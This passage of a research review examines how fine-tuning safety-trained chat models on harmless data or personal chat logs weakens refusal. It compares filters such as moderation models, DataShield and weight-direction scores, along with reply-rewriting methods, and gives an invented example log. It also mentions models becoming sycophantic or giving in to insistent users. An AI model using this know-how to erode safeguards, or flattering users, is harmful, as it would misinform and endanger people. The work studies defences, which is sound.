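Qwen2 7B lost 24 points on AdvBench and only 18 on Sorry-Bench, so Sorry-Bench is not always the more sensitive test. Five of the six models ended up between 35% and 41% on Sorry-Bench, although they had started anywhere from 54% to 93%. The training may have brought the models to a similar level of caution on borderline requests, but that is a guess from six results.

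### All the weights or an adapter

Another difference is that Guo, Xu and colleagues changed all the model's weights, while *Safety Offset Learning* used a small LoRA adapter attached to only two kinds of weight matrix. A provider with many users would probably use adapters too, so the milder result from *Safety Offset Learning* is closer to its situation.

The best evidence that this difference matters is the earlier comparison by Guo, Chen and colleagues. Training all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples removed most refusals, while training an adapter kept the model safe after 100 examples but not after 5,000. An adapter trained on 1,000 examples should fall between their two adapter results, which is compatible with a small loss of safety.

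In *Safety Offset Learning*, training an adapter on ordinary answers didn't teach the model to comply with harmful requests, even though the adapter was large enough to learn this. Training the same kind of adapter on openly harmful answers raised the model's AdvBench score to 4.64.

The same paper reports two more controls with harmless data. Llama 3.2 3B, trained with an adapter on 1,000 dialogue summaries from Samsum, answered 2% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase. When trained on 1,000 maths problems from GSM8K instead, it answered 3%. Qi, Panda and colleagues measured far more harm after training Llama 2's chat model on Samsum, but the model, the test and the amount of training all differ, so the comparison doesn't establish that using an adapter reduced the harm.

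The number of training steps doesn't explain the gap between the two 2026 controls for Llama 3.1 8B. Training all the weights took only about 12 steps (three passes over the data in batches of 256 examples), which was apparently enough to cause the damage. Training the adapter took 300 steps with batches of 4, at a learning rate five times as high, but changed the model's behaviour less.

Llama 3.3 70B lost 29 points on AdvBench, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost 6. The researchers cut the batch size to 8 for the 70B model, apparently to fit it into memory, which gives about 375 steps. Given the earlier finding about small batches, this could explain at least part of the difference, so the results don't establish that larger models are more fragile.

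Nobody has trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways on the same 1,000 examples and scored all the replies with both judges. The training method probably explains most of the conflict between the Sorry-Bench results, and the judges explain some of it. A small adapter trained on about a thousand harmless exchanges seems fairly safe for this model, but the adapter result with 5,000 examples suggests that it may not stay safe as the log grows.

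### Safety at a useful level of skill

When Guo, Chen and colleagues trained all the weights, the model's exam score fell sharply along with its refusals. Those safety figures therefore come from models that no sensible provider would release, because they had lost so much general knowledge.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose their training settings according to how well the model learns the task, and only then measure how safe it is. Otherwise the learning rate, adapter size and number of passes over the data are arbitrary, and two groups that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions.

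To test the effect of this, they trained adapters on four chat models with five harmless datasets, four of which have answers that a program can check. For each combination of model and dataset, they tried four adapter settings and tested the model on 1,840 harmful requests after each of five passes through the training data. The table shows two of the models at the settings that gave the highest accuracy. "Harmful" is the percentage of replies to the harmful requests that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged.

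| Training set | Llama 3.1 8B: correct | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful | Qwen3 4B: correct | Qwen3 4B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 | 57.7 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 8.5 |
| Science with reasoning | 48.1 → 74.1 | 5.1 → 3.6 | 29.5 → 75.3 | 27.0 → 14.2 |
| Multiple-choice science (ARC) | 76.4 → 85.6 | 5.1 → 6.5 | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 72.0 → 90.8 | 5.1 → 7.8 | 87.2 → 90.1 | 27.0 → 5.2 |

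For the Llama model, the changes in harmful replies are small and go in both directions. Qwen3 4B started out much less safe, and three of the four datasets made it safer. By this measure, training on harmless answers doesn't always weaken safety, and a model that starts with poor safety has less of it to lose.

Harm generally rose during the first one or two passes and then fell, while accuracy kept improving. An experiment that stops after one pass could therefore measure a loss of safety that would have shrunk by the time the model had learned its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. The pattern is compatible with the result that 5,000 examples do more damage than 100, since repeating examples is different from adding new ones.

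The jump to 48.7% for Qwen3 4B after multiple-choice training is mostly a measurement error. The model learned to answer with a single letter, and it then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these letters as unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful information. The researchers recommend also measuring how coherent the replies are, which they did with perplexity (how poorly another language model predicts the text). A similar error could occur when testing an assistant trained on a log of mostly curt confirmations such as "Done".

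Testing on a different set of harmful requests can also reverse the conclusion. After training on school maths, Llama 3.1 8B gave far fewer harmful replies than before on Sorry-Bench but more on a set of 500 requests that GPT-4o had classed as clearly harmful in intent.

Accuracy also matters when comparing ways to protect a model. SafeLoRA adjusts a trained adapter to keep it in line with the weight changes made by the model's original safety training. At its safest setting, it cut the Llama model's harmful replies after maths training from 6.9% to 2.5%, but accuracy fell from 68.5% to 49.7%, so the model kept only about a sixth of what it had gained from the training. Another setting gave 3.2% harmful replies and 67.8% accuracy, which is clearly a better trade-off.

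A personal log has no correct answers to score against, so it is less obvious what a provider should measure. The provider could leave the user's most recent conversations out of the training set and choose the settings that produce the best predictions of the assistant's replies in them. It could also ask the user which of two versions they prefer. Either way, the safety test should use the version the provider would deploy.

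### Harmless answers that the model would have refused

A harmless answer can still be a conflicting target, because models sometimes refuse harmless requests. *Safety Offset Learning* compared four fine-tuning runs that used the same harmless answers but paired them with requests that Llama 3.1 8B had refused 6%, 18%, 49% or 88% of the time. The model's harmfulness score on AdvBench after fine-tuning rose with the refusal rate, from 1.07 to 2.03. Each refusal rate had only one run, but the pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which training on an answer lowers refusal in proportion to the model's current chance of refusing.

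A provider that checks a personal log only for harmful content would therefore miss some answers that weaken refusal, such as one that tells a locked-out tenant how to open her own door. The provider could find these answers by running the starting model on the logged requests, as suggested in the first section.

A few such answers probably do little damage. When they made up a tenth of 1,000 training examples, Llama 3.2 3B answered 11% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 4% after training on ordinary data alone. The figure was only 15% when they made up half of the examples, and it rose steeply only when they made up more than 70%. In most logs, conflicting targets are likely to be a small minority.

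However, the number of answers that conflict with the model's refusals may matter as well as their share. The figure was 15% when 300 of 1,000 examples conflicted, but at least 56% when 1,000 conflicting examples were mixed with 2,000 ordinary ones. If the number does matter, a very long log could contain enough conflicting answers to weaken refusal even if they are a modest fraction of it.

Answers from a more permissive model don't seem to be a problem by themselves. In another run, the researchers kept ordinary Alpaca requests but used answers from a model with less strict safety training. After fine-tuning on these, Llama 3.2 3B answered 5% of AdvBench requests without a refusal phrase, almost the same as after fine-tuning on the original answers, though its harmfulness score was a little higher (1.24 instead of 1.04). A log from a more permissive assistant should therefore be most dangerous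 where the user asked for something that the starting model would decline, and much less dangerous where she asked for something ordinary, such as a recipe.

Ordinary datasets contain some conflicts too. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B replied to 3% of 200 Alpaca instructions with a refusal phrase. Some of these replies were probably statements of inability, since phrases such as "I cannot" counted as refusals. This may still help explain why Heimann and Jacob's small Llama model lost much more of its tendency to refuse after training on Alpaca than after training on school maths, since a model has hardly any reason to refuse a maths problem.

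A low rate of conflict with the starting model is a good sign, but harmless data can still do damage without much conflict. *Safety Offset Learning* also tested a set of Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because they resemble harmful data inside the model. Llama 3.1 8B had refused only 2% of those requests, yet after training on them it scored 1.59 on AdvBench, 2.24 on HarmBench and 1.88 on Sorry-Bench, all higher than after training on ordinary Alpaca examples. The same set made no consistent difference for Llama 3.2 3B.

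### The starting model's own training

The same harmless training can weaken refusal more in one model than in another, even if both refused equally well beforehand. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained several 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, then gave them all the same kind of instruction tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. After this tuning, all the models seemed similarly safe. The researchers then fine-tuned each one on GSM8K and measured the attack success rate again.

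| Text in the first stage of training | Attack success rate after GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus careful rewrites of risky text | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals of the most harmful material | 25.1% |
| The same plus lessons on why such material is harmful | 20.0% |

The maths training nearly quadrupled the attack success rate of the model first trained on ordinary web text. Removing all risky text made the result worse, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognise or handle such text. Including refusals and explanations in the first stage roughly halved the final rate.

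Marking unsafe passages with a special tag during this first stage lowered the rate further, to about 8%. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. These findings suggest that refusal survives later training better when the model learns about harm early than when it sees safety examples only near the end.

A provider that adapts existing models usually can't change how they were first trained, but it can choose among them. The models looked alike before the maths training, so a safety test at that point wouldn't have shown which one to pick. A better test would fine-tune each candidate on a small harmless dataset and compare how much refusal is left. The experiment used small models and one fine-tuning dataset, so the ranking might be different for large assistants trained on chats.

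### The missing test on a real user's log

None of the experiments in this section trained a model on a single user's log or used WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareGPT (a site where people posted their ChatGPT conversations) as the harmless training data. Vicuna was trained on ShareGPT conversations, but it started as a base model rather than a safety-trained one, so it doesn't show how such data affects a safety-trained model. Any conclusion about personal assistants is therefore an inference from experiments on other harmless data.

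Alpaca covers thousands of unrelated subjects, while a personal log covers the same few repeatedly. That could confine the damage to those subjects or strengthen whatever the model learns from the repeated conversations.

The training examples in these experiments are also single exchanges, whereas chats can run to dozens of turns. An adapter trained on long conversations might become more compliant mainly late in a conversation, after much friendly, harmless discussion. The usual safety tests would miss this because they put the harmful request in the first message. Nobody knows yet whether it happens, but a provider could check by placing the same requests at the end of ordinary conversations from the log.

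Researchers could use public data to measure how training on real logs affects refusal. They could take the WildChat users with the longest histories and count how often the starting model refuses a request that the assistant answered in each user's log. They could then train one adapter on each history and, for comparison, another on the same number of Alpaca examples. If refusal weakened only in the adapters trained on logs with many of those requests, most users' logs would be fairly safe to train on. If it weakened equally in all the adapters, the harmless conversations themselves would be the cause.

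## Experiments that filter or rewrite the logged replies

Before training on a log, a provider can remove replies that seem likely to weaken refusal, or have a model rewrite them. In one set of experiments on public data, removing the riskiest fifth of the examples prevented about half of the loss of safety. Two groups have used real chat logs to correct a model's replies, but they measured whether the model became more helpful, not whether it still refused.

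### Removing unsafe answers with a moderation model

The simplest filter runs a moderation model over every exchange and drops the ones it labels unsafe. A log with WildChat's rate of toxic replies would lose dozens of exchanges. Removing them is probably worthwhile, since training on only 100 openly harmful answers removed most of the refusals from Llama 2's chat model. But a polite answer to a harmful request may get past the filter, and moderation models aren't designed to catch harmless answers that weaken refusal when a model is trained on them.

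In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a moderation model can rank harmless examples by risk. They had Llama Guard 3 estimate how likely each example in Alpaca and Dolly was to be unsafe. They then trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 examples with the highest estimates and, separately, on the 1,000 with the lowest. On DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, the starting model gave harmful replies 11% of the time. Training on 1,000 random examples raised this to 26% for Alpaca and 22% for Dolly.

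The ranking was somewhat useful for Alpaca, where the examples that Llama Guard rated least safe led to 40% harmful replies and those it rated safest led to 19%. For Dolly, the order was reversed, with 41% for the least safe and 55% for the safest, and both groups led to more harmful replies than a random sample. Llama Guard's estimates probably differ very little among harmless examples, so the ranking may mostly reflect something other than risk.

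Another safety model did better in a different experiment. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) ranked Dolly examples with a reward model that rates how safe a reply is. Qwen3 8B gave harmful replies 60% of the time after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples and 5% after training on the 1,000 safest. The two experiments used different starting models and tests, so they don't show that reward models are better filters in general, but they do suggest that a provider should test its moderation tool before relying on it.

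### Removing answers that the starting model would refuse

To look for conflicting targets, a provider can give the starting model each logged request several times and delete the logged answer if the model refuses even once. None of the filtering experiments described here tests this method directly. *Safety Offset Learning* provides the best evidence for it, having found that harmless answers weaken refusal more when they respond to requests the model tends to refuse.

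The earlier one-logit calculation gives an idea of how many attempts the provider needs. If the model refuses a request with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts produce answers with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the logged answer stays in the training set. An answer that stays lowers the refusal logit in proportion to $p$, so the average push that gets past the filter is

$$p\,(1-p)^k$$

With the filter and five attempts, the push from an answer is never more than about 0.067, which it reaches when the model refuses one time in six. Without the filter, the push is almost 1 for an answer to a request that the model nearly always refuses. The filter mainly misses answers to requests that the model seldom refuses, and those answers do the least direct harm.

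With five attempts per prompt, a log of 2,000 replies requires 10,000 new replies, each labeled by a judge. If the judge mistakes 1% of answers for refusals, the provider will also delete about 5% of the ordinary exchanges, or nearly 100.

The provider also has to choose how much of the conversation to include when prompting the starting model. Including all of it gives the best estimate of how strongly training on the logged answer will push the model away from refusing, because training uses the same input. But if an earlier assistant complied with several bad requests in that conversation, the starting model may go along with the next one. Asking the same question on its own could reveal a conflict with the logged answer that would not show up with the full conversation.

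The filter would also delete good answers, such as the instructions for the locked-out tenant, which can serve as contrast examples and limit over-refusal. A provider could keep them by deleting an answer only if a second judge agrees that the request is harmful, but the remaining answers would still train the assistant to refuse less. It is hard to tell without an experiment whether this effect would outweigh the benefit of the contrast examples.

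### Scoring harmless examples with the model's internal states

Training on some harmless examples weakens refusal even though the starting model would rarely refuse the requests in them. He, Xia and Henderson made an early attempt to identify such examples in *What Is in Your Safe Data?* (2024). Their paper is one of several to report that fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples can severely weaken safety. They scored examples in two ways. The first compares the model's internal state at the end of an example with its state at the end of known harmful examples. The second compares gradients, which show how training on an example would change the weights, and gives a high score to examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful examples more than those of safe ones.

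DataShield also uses internal states, but it measures how far an example would move the model from refusing towards complying. It works as follows:

1. Take 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. Run both replies through the model and record its internal state at each layer, averaged over the tokens of the reply.
2. At each layer, subtract the average state for the refusals from the average state for the harmful answers. The result, $v$, is a direction that points from refusing to complying.
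3. Choose the layer where harmful answers and refusals separate most cleanly along this direction. This was layer 14 in both Llama models and layer 19 in Qwen2.5 7B.
4. At that layer, measure how much further the training reply lies along the direction than the reply that the model would have written itself.
5. Rank the examples by this difference and remove those at the top.

The score in step 4 is

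$$s(x) = \bigl(h(y_{\text{log}}) - h(y_{\text{own}})\bigr)\cdot v$$

where $h$ is the average internal state over a reply, $y_{\text{log}}$ is the reply in the training set, $y_{\text{own}}$ is the model's own reply, and $v$ has length 1. Suppose that the logged reply to a request lies at 2.1 along the direction. If the model's own reply would be a refusal at −1.5, the score is 3.6. If its own reply would be a similar answer at 1.9, the score is only 0.2. In principle, then, the score also detects conflicting targets.

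Zhang and colleagues use the model's internal state at the last token of the request in place of its own reply, because generating replies would take too long. To check this shortcut, they calculated average scores for several datasets, using both compliant and refusing replies, and compared them with GPT-4's ratings of how compliant the replies were. The correlation was above 0.9 for all three models. This shows that the score distinguishes compliance from refusal, but it is weaker evidence that the score can correctly rank two harmless answers.

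The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies on DirectHarm4 after training on the 1,000 examples that each method ranked highest or lowest. After training on the random samples, the rate was 26% for Alpaca and 22% for Dolly.

| Ranking method | Alpaca, highest | Alpaca, lowest | Dolly, highest | Dolly, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 40% | 19% | 41% | 55% |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 29% | 4% | 76% | 32% |
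| DataShield | 47% | 1% | 85% | 3% |

DataShield separated harmful from safe training data much better than Llama Guard did. It takes about half an hour on one graphics processor to score 10,000 examples, compared with 3.5 hours for the gradient score. DataShield would take about six minutes to score a log of 2,000 replies, but a provider with a million users with logs that size would need 100,000 processor-hours. The provider also needs access to the model's internal states, so it can't use DataShield with models that are only available to it through another company's service.

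### Removing the riskiest fifth

A provider would normally want to train on most of the log, not just the safest 1,000 replies. Zhang and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 examples from each dataset, removing the 2,000 with the highest scores, and training Llama 3.1 8B on the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on three tests.

| Training data | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
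|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 11.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 |
| Alpaca, all 10,000 | 61.8 | 47.5 | 34.5 |
| Alpaca, riskiest 2,000 removed | 32.5 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
| Dolly, all 10,000 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 59.7 |
| Dolly, riskiest 2,000 removed | 47.0 | 37.5 | 17.9 |

Filtering helped a lot on every test, but the model trained on filtered Dolly data still gave harmful replies several times as often as the starting model on DirectHarm4 and HarmBench, and a little more than twice as often on HEx-PHI. The gradient score from He et al. helped less, leaving harmful reply rates on DirectHarm4 of 52.0% for Alpaca and 71.5% for Dolly.

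Zhang and colleagues didn't compare this with removing 2,000 examples at random, which might also help a little because the model trains on less data. Their other results allow a rough estimate. Training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples led to 26% harmful replies on DirectHarm4, and training on 10,000 led to 62%. If harm rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples, 8,000 random examples would give about 58%. So most of the improvement to 32.5% probably comes from the choice of examples. (GradSafe, another filter in the comparison, reached 58.25%, about what random removal might have achieved.)

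They also report no scores for the tasks that Alpaca and Dolly are meant to teach, so it isn't clear how much the filter reduced usefulness. This matters because a provider can get zero harm by not training at all. It would be more informative to compare models trained on filtered and randomly reduced datasets at the same level of skill, for the reasons Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave.

### Scoring examples by their effect on the weights

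Wang and colleagues studied how a model's weights change during training. They trained one copy of the model on 3,000 unsafe examples and another to prefer safe replies. Subtracting the original weights from each copy gave them a "danger" direction and a "safety" direction. When they trained Qwen3 8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Safety declined slowly at first and then collapsed, even though the weights were moving more slowly by then.

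This pattern suggests that a model can tolerate some movement before it becomes much less safe. It would also help explain why an adapter can pass a safety test after a short log and fail it after a long one. However, the decline didn't always happen in two stages, as Llama 3.1 8B declined more evenly when trained on Alpaca.

To score an example $z$, Wang and colleagues calculate the change that one training step on it would make to each weight matrix that has an adapter. They scale each change to length 1, measure how much more it points in the danger direction than in the safety direction, and add up the results:

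$$s(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z)\rVert},\; V^{\text{danger}}_m - V^{\text{safety}}_m \right\rangle$$

Here $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the change to matrix $m$, and the two $V$ terms are the directions for that matrix, each scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote a dot product. If $\Delta W_m(z)$ is not scaled, examples with short replies tend to get high scores whether or not they are risky.

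Wang and colleagues then trained Qwen3 8B separately on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ranging from the highest scores to the lowest. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on CategoricalHarmfulQA, another set of harmful requests.

| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger and safety directions | 71 | 29 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
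| Reward model | 60 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3 | 29 | 39 | 22 | 16 |

With a good ranking, harm should fall from each group to the next. The new score did this in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. He and colleagues' gradient score put the least harmful group first for Qwen3 8B but ranked all five groups correctly for Llama 3.1 8B on the same data, so it may depend heavily on the model. The reward model is far simpler to use and separated the extremes nearly as well, with an average gap of 44 points between the highest and lowest groups across all the combinations, compared with 50 for the new score.

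The new score may also look better here than it would in practice. For the danger direction, Wang and colleagues replace the starting model with a copy from partway through a trial fine-tuning run, at a point where safety is especially sensitive to changes in the weights. They usually chose the most sensitive point, but sometimes took the third or fourth because the first didn't give scores that consistently predicted harm. They therefore made some choices after seeing the outcome they were trying to predict, whereas a provider would need to make them beforehand.

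Scores from Qwen3 8B also ranked training data correctly for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions and for Llama 3.1 8B. A provider could therefore score a log with a small model before training a larger one. But each experiment used only one group for training, so the results don't show what happens when a provider removes the riskiest group and trains on the other four together. Since the changes to the weights accumulate, four groups that each do modest damage could do much more together.

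### Keeping only the replies that the user liked

A provider that personalised an assistant by training only on replies the user liked would have little to train on. Jin and colleagues classified the user messages in WildChat and found that only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. At that rate, a log with 2,000 replies would have about 25 such messages.

This filter could also weaken refusal, because users sometimes praise a model for complying with a request that it should have declined. Suppose that an assistant refused a certain kind of request 90% of the time, so the odds of refusal in the log are 9 to 1. If the user praises an answer to such a request five times as often as a refusal, the odds among the praised replies are

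$$\frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{5} = 1.8$$

A model that fitted this filtered log perfectly would refuse only 64% of the time. Deleting refusals at random would lower the odds of refusal by the same factor for every request, but selecting by praise lowers them most where users most wanted the assistant to give in. Those may be the requests where refusal matters most.

In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) warn that a model that learns from a user's reactions may become sycophantic, agreeing with the user's beliefs when it should only adapt to their preferences. They advise against treating praise as evidence that a reply was correct. The same advice seems right when judging whether a model should have refused, though none of the experiments here trained a model on praised replies and then tested whether it still refused.

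Using complaints to remove bad replies has the same weakness. A user may complain because the assistant misunderstood her, or because it understood her and declined. A filter based only on the complaint can't reliably tell these cases apart. A provider that wants to use feedback would be safer applying it to style and accuracy, and deciding separately which refusals were right.

### Missing refusals and lost personal content

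Filtering can reduce the damage from training on a log of recipes and spreadsheet formulas, but it can't add refusals that the log doesn't contain. The model's response to a request about weapons still depends on what it learned before that training.

One DataShield result may seem to contradict this. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples from Alpaca, a harmless dataset, lowered its rate of harmful replies on DirectHarm4 from 11% to under 1%. Alpaca may contain a few refusals, and a score that measures compliance would tend to put these at the bottom. However, the lowest-scoring examples that Zhang and colleagues show from Dolly are short factual answers, such as one saying that cats don't have wings. A model trained on many short answers might answer harmful requests too briefly for its replies to count as harmful. It's hard to know what the model learned without a test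 of over-refusal or of how useful its replies are.

Filtering out those low-scoring examples could also make a personal assistant less useful. Zhang and colleagues found that the riskiest Dolly examples were mostly brainstorming and open questions with long replies, while the safest mostly involved sorting items into categories or finding facts in a given text. One of the riskiest is a request for the assistant's views on parenting, with a long, emotional answer. Another is a request for ways to fool a parent into believing that a child is too ill for school. A stricter assistant might decline that request, but people want a personal assistant to answer questions like the one about parenting.

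A filter that removes a fifth of the replies in a log could remove much more than a fifth of what makes the log personal. If the removed replies are on average twice as long as the others, they contain a third of the tokens. They may also contain most of the examples of how the user likes to talk through a decision, while the remaining replies mostly look up facts or reformat text, which the starting model can already do.

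A filter based on the starting model's refusals would remove little from a log about gardening, but it might remove much of the useful material from the log of a nurse who asks about overdoses or a novelist who writes about murder. The provider could estimate this loss by training one adapter on the filtered log and another on an equally large random sample of the original log, then comparing how well each predicts the assistant's replies in held-out conversations.

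A provider could also put some of the information it removed from the training data into the prompt. Hwang and colleagues had a model write a short list of a user's likely preferences, with a confidence rating for each, and revise it as it saw more evidence. In a test of predicting which flight a user would choose, Qwen3.5 9B was right 42% of the time without the list, 47% with the list in its prompt, and 76% after training with the list. Prompting alone therefore achieved only about a seventh of the gain from training. Lists written by the trained model raised the untrained model's accuracy to 54%, but a provider would have to do the training first to get them. People can read these lists, so a provider could also delete an entry like "dislikes being refused" before the model acts on it.

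### Regenerating the replies

A provider can replace a logged reply with one from the current model instead of deleting it. One reason to do this is that imitating old replies can make a model worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on replies from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat in which users often react to the assistant's replies. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%, and its score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Many of the logged replies came from older and weaker models, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

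This is close to what a personal assistant's provider would do, except that the log came from many users. Kleine Buening and colleagues included this experiment only to compare ordinary fine-tuning with their own method, and they didn't measure refusal. Testing the same trained model on a few hundred harmful requests would have provided some of the evidence missing from the previous section.

If the current model simply answers every request again, the new replies should disturb its refusals much less. But they also give it almost nothing to learn. On average, a model's own replies don't push its weights in any direction:

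$$\sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The sum runs over all possible replies $y$ to the request $x$. The effects of replies that make refusal more likely and those that make it less likely cancel out, as in the earlier one-logit calculation for a log that the starting model wrote. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and only if the provider samples replies with the model's own probabilities. Many passes over the same few samples can still teach the model to repeat them.

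Common sampling settings also change the share of refusals. Jin and colleagues generated replies at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely. If a single token determines whether a model answers or refuses, and the model refuses a request 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, it would refuse only about 20% of the time at 0.6. Training on those replies would make it refuse less often. For a request that it usually refuses, training would make it refuse more often.

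The user's log can teach the model something only if the rewriting uses information from it, such as the old reply or the user's reaction. That information can bring back the original problem, because a rewritten answer to a harmful request is still harmful, even in the model's own words.

### Restating the old answer

Yang, Pang and colleagues took this approach in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024). They gave a chat model each request with its answer from the training set, had it restate the answer in its own words, and trained it on the restatement. They reported that the model kept more of its safety behavior than it did after training on the original answers. This result fits the first-tokens account.

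The experiment's training data came from public datasets, so the results don't show how well restating works on a chat log with conflicting targets. A provider would have to decide what to do if the model declines to restate an answer. Using the original answer would bring back the conflicting target. Keeping the model's refusal would add a refusal to a real user request, which filtering can't do. But if the model wrongly declines a harmless request, training on that refusal would reinforce the mistake.

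Restating also removes some of the log's personal style. If the user has spent months getting an assistant to be blunt, the current model may make the replies polite again. The restated replies would still contain the facts, but the provider might need to tell the model which habits to keep.

### Rewriting with the user's feedback

Jin and colleagues kept the user messages from WildChat and had Llama 3.1 8B write new assistant replies. They found that 27% of user messages asked again for the same thing and gave some feedback on the previous reply. For each of these, they showed the model its reply and the feedback and asked for a revision, with instructions to follow safety and ethical guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise. They then used preference training to teach the model to favour the revision over its first reply.

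A judge model preferred Llama's replies to ChatGPT's original replies 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. Jin and colleagues didn't measure refusal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the safety instruction worked. If the model followed it, the revisions would at least contain fewer harmful answers than a log of what happened after the user insisted.

Their quality filters make the effect on refusal hard to guess. The filters keep a pair only if the first reply's length is at least 1,878, presumably in characters. The typical refusals in Kireyev's data were far shorter, so this rule probably removes almost every pair whose first reply was a refusal. That prevents the model from learning to favour a compliant revision over a refusal, but it also removes examples in which the assistant should have kept refusing.

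Another filter drops a revision if a reward model that takes the user's preferences into account scores it below the first reply. If the first reply was harmful and the safety instruction turned the revision into a refusal, the reward model might score the refusal lower because it isn't what the user wanted, and the filter would then discard the safer reply. Jin and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A provider could check by having people read a sample of the discarded revisions.

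The filters are needed because the rewrites helped little without them. The gain on the comparison with ChatGPT was only about 2.5 points without quality filtering and about 23 points with it. Training on 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users, so a single person's log may give smaller gains than the headline result. Jin and colleagues excluded anyone with more than 100 conversations, because such accounts often belonged to automated programs. That rule would exclude most long-term users of a personal assistant.

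### Learning from the user's next message

Kleine Buening and colleagues don't generate a new reply at all. They run the model on the logged reply twice, once as usual and once with the user's next message added to the prompt, and compare the probability of each token:

$$A_i = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here $o$ is the user's next message and $y_i$ is the token at position $i$ in the reply. If the token is less likely with the message in context than without it, $A_i$ is negative and training lowers the token's probability. If a user asks for a yes or no and then complains that the assistant wrote a whole sentence, the unwanted words get negative values. If the user changes the subject, $A_i$ is usually close to zero.

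After training on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, Qwen3 8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and got slightly better on the other main tests. In a separate experiment with simulated users, Qwen3 4B learned a preferred writing style. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its replies to the original model's more than 85% of the time. None of these tests measured refusal.

The method could weaken refusal when a user gives a good reason for a request. In the lock example from the first section, the user's explanation makes the model more likely to answer. Suppose it lowers the probability of the refusal's first word from 0.8 to 0.1. That word's value is then $\ln(0.1/0.8)$, or about −2.1, so training makes the refusal less likely. But training does this for the original input, which didn't contain the explanation, so the model may learn to answer anyone who asks the question, even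 without an explanation.

A user who merely insists could have the same effect if the model tends to give in. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish harmless follow-ups from attempts to make the model less safe. They suggest adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's message, much as Jin and colleagues did. This might stop the model from giving in to pressure, but it wouldn't solve the lock problem, since the model should answer once the user has explained.

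Hwang and colleagues use a similar method but also give the model their list of the user's preferences in both runs. This makes it easier to see what the model has inferred about the user, though their benchmarks test personalisation rather than refusal.

### Six exchanges after filtering and rewriting

The invented log below shows how differently these methods can treat the same replies. In this example, the assistant that wrote the replies was more permissive than the starting model. The outcomes are plausible guesses, not experimental results.

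| Logged exchange | Moderation model | Starting model's refusals | Compliance score | Praised replies only | Regenerated reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing list for a camping trip; no reaction | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | A similar list |
| Long advice about leaving her job; user says thanks | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept | Similar advice in a different tone |
| Obscene limerick about her boss; no reaction | Removed | Kept | Removed | Removed | Another limerick |
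| How to open her own front door; user says thanks | Kept | Removed | Kept | Kept | Possibly a refusal |
| How to read her ex-husband's messages secretly, answered politely; user says thanks | Kept | Removed | Removed | Kept | A refusal |
| Request for a fake doctor's note, refused; user complains | Kept | Kept | Kept | Removed | A refusal |

Training only on praised replies gives the worst result here, because it keeps the instructions for spying on the ex-husband and drops the only refusal. Filtering with the moderation model also keeps those instructions, because the reply is polite, and removes a limerick that may have done no harm. Filtering by asking the starting model removes the spying reply, but also the useful advice about the front door. Filtering by compliance score removes the spying reply too, along with the most personal exchange in the log.

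Regenerating the replies turns the spying answer into a refusal, so the new log has two refusals instead of one. The provider would still need to check the front-door reply and perhaps add the user's explanation to the input so that the model has a reason to help. It would also have to deal with any later messages from the user that no longer make sense after a refusal, such as "Thanks, and how do I hide the app?" The provider could end the conversation at the refusal, or keep the message and have the model refuse again.

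## Experiments that add refusals or give them more weight

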